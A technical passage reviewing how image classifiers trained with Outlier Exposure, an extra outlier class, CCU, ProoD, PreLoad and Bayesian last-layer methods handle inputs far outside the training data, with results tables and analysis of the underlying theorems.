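With Outlier Exposure, three of the five classifiers accepted none of the uniform noise at its normal size, but the Fashion-MNIST networks accepted 11.3% of it on average and the CIFAR-100 networks 41.0%. The CIFAR-10 network accepted none of the unscaled noise but all of it once it was multiplied by 10,000. Its AUROC on the scaled noise was 3.6%, so it was almost always more confident on the noise than on its own test images.

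On MNIST, Outlier Exposure accepted only 56.6% of the scaled noise when training started from scratch. It accepted 99.0% when Rashid and colleagues instead added the outliers in ten extra epochs after ordinary training. Ten epochs of fine-tuning may be too few to change the outer regions a network has already formed.

The MNIST results also depend heavily on direction. The network with an extra class rejected all the scaled noise but accepted 99.9% of the noise moved in a random direction. A likely reason is that photographs are brighter than digits on a black background, so a network can learn to assign bright images to the extra class. Scaling noise makes it brighter, but moving it in a random direction doesn't change its average brightness much. This result weakens the evidence from Hein and colleagues' MNIST network, which they tested only on scaled noise.

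### Why energy fine-tuning fails

The energy of an input is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k. Training lowers it on labelled images and raises it on outliers, and a detector then accepts inputs with low energy. Energy falls as the largest logit grows, so an input far along a ray gets very low energy. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while 20, 10 and 0 give −20. For four of the five classifiers, the AUROC with energy fine-tuning was 0.0% in both tests, meaning that practically every far-away input had lower energy than every real image.

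Unlike confidence, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. With logits of −20, −30 and −40, the confidence is 0.99995, but the energy is +20, which marks the input as an outlier. If every logit falls as an input is scaled up, the energy rises and the detector rejects the input, even though confidence tends to 1. This may be why energy fine-tuning rejected most of the scaled noise on Fashion-MNIST. However, nothing in the training makes every logit fall for inputs beyond the range of the outliers, and on the other datasets at least one logit evidently rose.

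### Runs that succeed or fail completely

The standard errors for the extra class show how individual runs behaved. If one of five networks accepts all the far-away inputs and the other four accept none, the average is 20% and the standard error is 20 points. If two networks accept them all, the average is 40% and the standard error is 24.5, and if four do, the values are 80% and 20. The table shows these values for the three colour datasets, so each trained network must have either accepted essentially all the scaled noise or rejected all of it.

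The same networks behaved almost identically on ordinary outliers. The CIFAR-10 networks with an extra class accepted 0.5 ± 0.1% of house numbers and 0.6 ± 0.1% of LSUN scenes. The labelled images and training outliers fix the network's behaviour near them, but the slopes of the logits in the outer regions can differ greatly without affecting the training loss. The random starting weights and the order of the training images can therefore determine whether the extra class or one of the real classes has the greatest slope.

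The colour classifiers treat thousands of random directions nearly alike because they are wide residual networks, which apply the same filters everywhere in an image and average the results over all positions before the last layer. Any two noise images then produce nearly the same average features, and therefore nearly the same output. The greyscale classifiers are LeNets, whose fully connected layers treat each position differently. This fits the less clear-cut figures for Fashion-MNIST.

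The extra class did better than Outlier Exposure in this test, as one would expect if it needs only the greatest slope while Outlier Exposure's even split needs all slopes to be equal. On CIFAR-10, four of five networks with an extra class rejected the scaled noise, and none of the five trained with Outlier Exposure did. But five runs are too few to show how reliable the extra class is. With one failure in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.5% to 72%. On SVHN, four of the five networks with an extra class failed. A developer couldn't have predicted this from ordinary outliers, because the SVHN networks accepted 0.0% of photographs from three other datasets.

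### Which real inputs can lie this far out

A correctly working pipeline clips images to a fixed range, so their values can't end up far outside the data range. Software errors can easily push them there. For example, passing pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1 multiplies the input by 255, which is larger than every median scale Hein and colleagues measured except the one for the MNIST network with ACET.

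Tables of measurements are more likely to contain values far outside the training range. Developers usually standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that body temperature has a mean of 37.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 °C in the training data. If someone enters 98.6, the normal temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the standardised value is 88. If the hospital's database uses −999 for a missing value and nobody removes it, the standardised value is about −1,480. With two classes and a logit difference that grows by 0.1 per standard deviation, an increase of 88 standard deviations raises an even split to 99.98% confidence.

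These errors change only one value in the input, so they differ from both of Rashid and colleagues' tests. Ulmer and Cinà's theory covers such errors, but the measurements of scaled noise don't show how far one value has to move before low-confidence training stops working.

Sensors can produce similar extremes. Suppose the readings from a thermometer in a cooled cabinet had a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees during data collection. If the door stays open and the temperature rises by 5 degrees, the standardised reading rises by 500. The measurement is correct, but the situation never occurred in the classifier's training data.

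A simple check for values outside the training range, made without the classifier, would flag every scaled image in the experiments above. The check works less well for quantities with no natural limit, such as payment amounts or particle counts, because a value a thousand times larger than any in the training data may be genuine. It is also harder to apply when a classifier receives features from another network, because the proper range of those features may be unknown.

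Another simple precaution is to clip each value to its training range. This rules out far-away inputs, but it doesn't make the classifier less confident on the clipped ones. In Hein and colleagues' tests of ordinary networks, more than 98% of clipped noise images received over 95% confidence. Low-confidence training becomes useful again for these inputs, because they lie in the region where the developer can sample outliers.

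Networks with layer normalisation, whose logits stay bounded, may behave differently. Rashid and colleagues tested only LeNets and wide residual networks, which don't normally contain such layers, so a developer would have to measure how confident a layer-normalised network becomes far from the data. This should be easier than for a plain ReLU network, because confidence normally levels off as an input is scaled up, and one test at a very large scale gives roughly its final value in that direction.

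## Designs that guarantee low confidence far from the data

A classifier with an extra class for outliers rejected scaled noise in some training runs and accepted it in others, because training outliers inside the pixel range don't constrain the network's output outside that range. A developer who needs low confidence there has to build it into the network's formula.

The formula needs a quantity that tracks how far an input is from the data. Radial basis networks and a design called CCU measure the distance in input space. Two later designs, ProoD and PreLoad, rely on hidden units whose outputs grow as the input moves away, so their guarantee does not hold wherever those units stop growing.

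### Radial basis networks

A radial basis network computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, one centred on each training example xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

γ sets how quickly the bell-shaped functions fall toward zero with distance. Far from every training example, these functions are all close to zero, so the logits are too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

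Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a distance that is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

The result holds because no bell is higher than exp(−γr²) at x, so two logits can differ by at most A·exp(−γr²). The condition limits this difference to ln(1 + Kε), which keeps every probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 1,000, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds 3.04. Making the weights a thousand times larger increases this distance only to 4.02.

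The theorem holds in every direction and for any finite weights, so training can't break it. But Hein and colleagues ran no experiments with these networks. Meinke and Hein describe ordinary distance between pixels as a relatively bad measure of how different two images are, and a photograph classifier that depends on it is less accurate as a result. A developer could instead apply the bell-shaped functions to the features of a deep network. The guarantee would then apply to distance between features, and an input far from the training images can still have features close to those of one of them. Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

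### CCU: two density models

CCU, which stands for "certified certain uncertainty", keeps an ordinary classifier and mixes its output with an even split. Meinke and Hein define the final probability of class y as

p(y|x) = w(x) · (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − w(x)) · 1/K

w(x) = D(x) / (D(x) + λ·O(x))

Here D is a model of the density of the labelled data, O is a model of the density of the training outliers, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Each model is an average of 100 Gaussians. Where D is a thousand times larger than O, the mixed prediction is almost the same as the classifier's own. Where D is a thousand times smaller than O, the mixed prediction's confidence is at most 0.101 with ten classes. The mixing never changes which class has the highest probability.

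Both densities tend to zero far from the data, so the prediction there depends on which falls faster. The theorem requires every Gaussian in the outlier model to be wider than every Gaussian in the data model. A Gaussian's log density falls with the squared distance from its centre divided by twice its squared width, so the data model's density falls faster in every direction, and the prediction tends to an even split across the classes. After each training step, Meinke and Hein raise any outlier width that has dropped below twice the largest data width, so that training can't violate the condition. The theorem holds for any classifier, even a ReLU network that is certain nearly everywhere.

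In a simplified case with 3,072 pixel values, one Gaussian models the data and another with the same centre models the outliers. The data Gaussian has width σ, and the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide. Samples from the data Gaussian lie about 55σ from the centre, and the two densities are equal at about 75.4σ. At 75σ the network uses the classifier's prediction, and at 76σ it gives every class equal probability.

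Meinke and Hein also give an explicit distance beyond which the prediction is nearly even across classes. The last term of the printed formula seems to lack a factor of √2, and in the simplified case the formula gives about 53σ, which is too short. This factor affects neither the limit nor their second result, which bounds confidence over a whole ball of inputs.

Confidence in a ball of radius R around an input can be bounded by assuming the worst case for each Gaussian. The distance to each data Gaussian is reduced by R, and the distance to each outlier Gaussian is increased by R. This puts an upper limit on the ratio of D to O in the ball, and so on confidence. A search then found the largest R that kept this limit at 1.1 times the minimum confidence, or 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred.

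Meinke and Hein searched these balls for confident inputs near uniform noise, using 500 steps. For networks trained with Outlier Exposure, the search succeeded around all 200 noise images on all five datasets. For CCU it never succeeded, as the bound guarantees.

The next table shows test errors. The last column gives the share of the classifier's own test images on which CCU's confidence is less than 1.1 times the minimum.

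| Labelled data | Error, ordinary | Error, Outlier Exposure | Error, CCU | Own test images with a nearly even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 5.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 1.30% |

CCU loses almost no accuracy except on CIFAR-100, where its error is 2.6 points above the ordinary network's, though Meinke and Hein conclude that it loses none. CCU also gives about one CIFAR-10 test image in 19 a prediction that is hardly distinguishable from "no idea" (last column). Meinke and Hein don't give the same count for Outlier Exposure, so some of these cases may not be due to the density models.

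On unfamiliar photographs, CCU does about as well as Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-10 classifiers, CCU's AUROC was 98.2% on house numbers and 94.2% on CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 98.8% and 95.3% for Outlier Exposure. An average of 100 Gaussians over pixel values is too crude to tell a classroom from a truck, so the low confidence on such pictures has to come from the classifier itself, which learned it from the training outliers.

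### ProoD: a separate outlier discriminator

Meinke and colleagues point out that CCU gives no guarantee for outliers close to the data. Their own design, ProoD, uses the same mixture of a classifier's output and an even split, but a small second network supplies the weight w(x). This discriminator produces a number g(x), and w(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))). Whatever the classifier does, the confidence can't exceed

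w(x) + (1 − w(x))/K

If the discriminator's weight is at most 0.2 throughout some neighbourhood, a ten-class network's confidence there is at most 0.28. Only the discriminator needs checking, so the classifier can be any size.

The check uses interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its upper limit is 1.9, from the highest a and the lowest b, and its lower limit is 0.9, from the lowest a and the highest b. The limits are always valid, but they ignore how the units' values depend on each other, so they tend to loosen with depth. The discriminator therefore has only five layers. Its training lowers the upper limit on g for all inputs within 0.01 per pixel of each outlier, a thirtieth of the distance used in ACET.

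After training the discriminator, Meinke and colleagues freeze it and train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure loss on the mixed prediction. They add a constant to g because the discriminator alone rates real images as too likely to be outliers. The constant improves ordinary performance but weakens the guarantee. Adding 3, as they do for CIFAR-10, raises a weight of 0.048 to 0.50 and the ceiling on a ten-class network's confidence from 0.14 to 0.55.

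The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the "altered" columns, each outlier can be altered by up to 0.01 per pixel to raise the classifier's confidence. The Outlier Exposure figure is the AUROC measured after a search for such changes, and the ProoD figure is a proven lower bound.

| Outliers | Outlier Exposure | ProoD | Outlier Exposure, altered | ProoD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
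| CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 0.9% | at least 46.1% |
| SVHN house numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% | 0.0% | at least 53.3% |
| LSUN classrooms | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.7% | at least 58.3% |
| blurred noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | at least 38.2% |

ProoD classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.91% for Outlier Exposure. GOOD, an earlier certified method that applies the interval limits to the classifier itself, reached only about 87%. ProoD's main drawback is training time. The CIFAR discriminator took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with a little over four for the classifier. A developer can also attach the discriminator to a finished classifier without retraining it, but the guarantees are then a little weaker.

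The proven figures are modest in absolute terms, and on CIFAR-100 they fall to between 9.0% and 22.5%. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, can prove a useful limit on the share of altered outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

The guarantee far from the data comes from requiring all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The inputs to this layer are the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. Far enough along a ray, each output follows a straight line, which must be flat or rising because a falling line would eventually go below zero. If at least one output rises, its negative weight makes g tend to minus infinity, so w tends to zero and the confidence tends to 1/K. For example, with a single unit whose output is 3α + 1, a weight of −0.5 and a bias of 4, g is 3.5 − 1.5α, so w is 0.88 at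 α = 1 and 0.00001 at α = 10.

The theorem requires at least one unit to grow along the ray. This condition can fail on a whole cone of directions, unlike the ties in the theorem on ReLU classifiers, which have zero volume when that theorem's own condition holds. If every unit in the last hidden layer switches off along a ray, g equals the bias, which is its highest possible value because the other terms can only lower it. Such an input therefore gets at least as high a weight as any real image, and the output keeps the classifier's own prediction, which is probably close to certain that far from the data.

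Meinke and colleagues found that GOOD's last hidden layer was inactive in every outer region they examined. For ProoD, they searched for bad directions with an optimiser that tried to keep g high at distances of 100 and then 1,000 from the origin. Along all 100 directions it found, w still fell to zero. This is good evidence that bad directions are rare or hard to reach in this network, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

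### PreLoad: an extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues change a single formula. In an ordinary network, every logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features Gⱼ(x) plus a bias. PreLoad adds an extra class, trains it on outliers, and gives it the logit

z(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ · Gⱼ(x)² + b, with every uⱼ positive

In an outer region, the features grow at most in proportion to α, so the ordinary logits do too, while the extra logit grows with α². Suppose there is one feature of size G, an ordinary class has the logit 2G, and the extra class has the logit 0.01G² − 5. At G = 10, the ordinary logit is 20 and the extra logit is −4. The extra logit becomes the larger one at about G = 202, and at G = 1,000 it is 9,995, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary class. Even powers matter because features can be negative in some networks, and a square grows with the size of the feature whatever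 its sign.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any kind of network, no ordinary class's probability tends to 1 along a ray (Theorem 4). This is a weak guarantee, since the probability could still tend to 0.9995. For ReLU networks, they prove that the extra class has the highest probability far along almost every ray (Theorem 6).

The proof of Theorem 6 takes the size of the feature vector to infinity. To allow this, the theorem assumes that the matrix V that produces the features in each linear region has no two identical rows. Hein and colleagues made the same assumption about the rows for the classes, where it is mild, but it is much stronger for features. Two ReLU units that are both off in a region both have a row of zeros, and this must happen often in a last layer with hundreds of units. As stated, the theorem would therefore cover few real networks. However, the proof needs only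 one feature that keeps growing along the ray, which is the same condition as ProoD's.

If the features instead settle at fixed values, so do all the logits, and the squares no longer guarantee that the extra class wins. When all features vanish, the extra logit drops to b, its lowest possible value, and each ordinary logit equals its own bias. The extra class then wins only if b is the largest bias, which the design doesn't ensure. With b = −5 and ten ordinary biases of zero, each ordinary class gets a probability of about 0.1 and the extra class 0.0007. Confidence is low, but a detector that relies on the extra class would accept the input. If one of the ordinary biases were 5, that class would get 0.94.

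Layer normalisation causes a milder version of the problem. It gives the features a nearly fixed length, so their squares carry hardly any information about distance, and PreLoad would not make such a network reject far-away inputs.

The gap did not matter in the experiments, where PreLoad rejected all the far-away noise, whether Rashid and colleagues trained it from scratch or fine-tuned an ordinary network. But they tested only one scale, 10,000, and neither theorem gives the scale at which the extra class takes over. The results therefore don't show whether PreLoad also rejects noise at a scale of 10 or 50, where ordinary networks are already certain.

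Developers could close the gap in both designs by adding a term that grows with the input itself. In PreLoad, this means adding a small multiple of the squared length of x to the extra logit. A ReLU network's logits grow no faster than the length of x, so the extra class would have the largest logit far enough out in every direction, regardless of the features. With a multiple of 0.0001 and uniform noise in the CIFAR-10 format, the added term is about 0.1 at normal size and 10 million at a scale of 10,000. Logits that grow by 10 per unit of scale reach only 100,000 at that scale, and the added term would overtake them at a scale of about 100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 99.9% confident by a scale of about 8, so this network could still be wrong at scales between about 8 and 100. Neither team tested such a term.

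### Uncertain weights

As an input moves outward along a ray, the confidence of a two-class Bayesian ReLU network approaches a limit below 1. In their 2020 paper, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to guarantee this. The version of their method that needed the least compute increased the time to classify the CIFAR-10 test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. On noise scaled by 2,000, it lowered mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for ten-class CIFAR-10, but mean confidence for MNIST was still 99.9%.

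Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) add a random function to each logit, with mean zero and variance that grows as α³. Its typical size therefore grows as α to the power 1.5 and eventually exceeds that of the ordinary logits, which grow only as α. Far from the data, each draw of the random functions strongly favours one class, but every class is equally likely to be favoured, so the average probability of each class tends to 1/K along every ray. The published proof uses approximations, but this symmetry argument gives the same limit without them. Near the data, the function is tiny and has little effect. To affect unfamiliar images as well, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the hidden layers and tune its size on noise. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10, apparently the share of outliers accepted, was then 24.2%, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary network, but calibration was slightly worse.

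### Far-away noise and unfamiliar pictures

Rashid and colleagues tested the same networks on far-away noise and on six ordinary outlier families, so the results can be compared directly. One of their baselines fits a mixture of Gaussians to the last-layer features of an ordinary network and treats low-density inputs as outliers. The table shows the share of outliers that CIFAR-10 networks accept when they accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

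| Network | Noise scaled by 10,000 | Noise moved in a random direction | Average of six ordinary families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Extra class | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The Gaussian mixture works perfectly far from the data but poorly near it, while Outlier Exposure works well near the data but poorly far from it. The mixture's average acceptance rate of 38.0% is lower than its rate on real images because two of the six outlier families are noise. On the four families of real images, it accepted 54.0% on average, more than the 47.5% that the ordinary network accepted by confidence alone. On MNIST, the mixture accepted 81.3% of uniform noise at its normal size and none when the noise was multiplied by 10,000.

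PreLoad does well in both tests because the squares in its extra logit handle the far-away noise and its training on outliers handles the ordinary families. Its 6.0% on those families is close to the 5.7% of the plain extra class, which trains on the same outliers but has no squares. The comparison with Outlier Exposure slightly favours PreLoad, because Rashid and colleagues tuned PreLoad's training settings but mostly used fixed ones for Outlier Exposure. PreLoad sometimes does worse than the plain extra class. With MNIST as the labelled data, it accepted 29.7% of handwritten letters, while the plain extra class accepted 17.0%.

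A guarantee about far-away inputs doesn't limit a network's confidence on unfamiliar kinds of ordinary pictures, because those pictures lie within the pixel range, where the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, replacing a network's logits with zeros outside that range gives perfect behaviour at every large distance but changes nothing on a photograph of a classroom. Any two images in the CIFAR-10 format are at most 55 units apart, while the far-away tests use inputs at least about 10,000 units away.

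CCU's explicit bounds reach into the pixel range, but only for outliers that pixel statistics can identify, such as uniform noise. ProoD's bounds apply to any image, including one from a type of outlier not seen in training, but each bound depends on the discriminator's output on that image. If the discriminator wrongly classifies a classroom photo as a CIFAR-10 image, the certified upper bound on confidence is correct but too high to be useful.

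The separation is clearest in the CIFAR-100 results, where PreLoad accepted none of the far-away noise but 80.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly more than the ordinary network's 79.2%.
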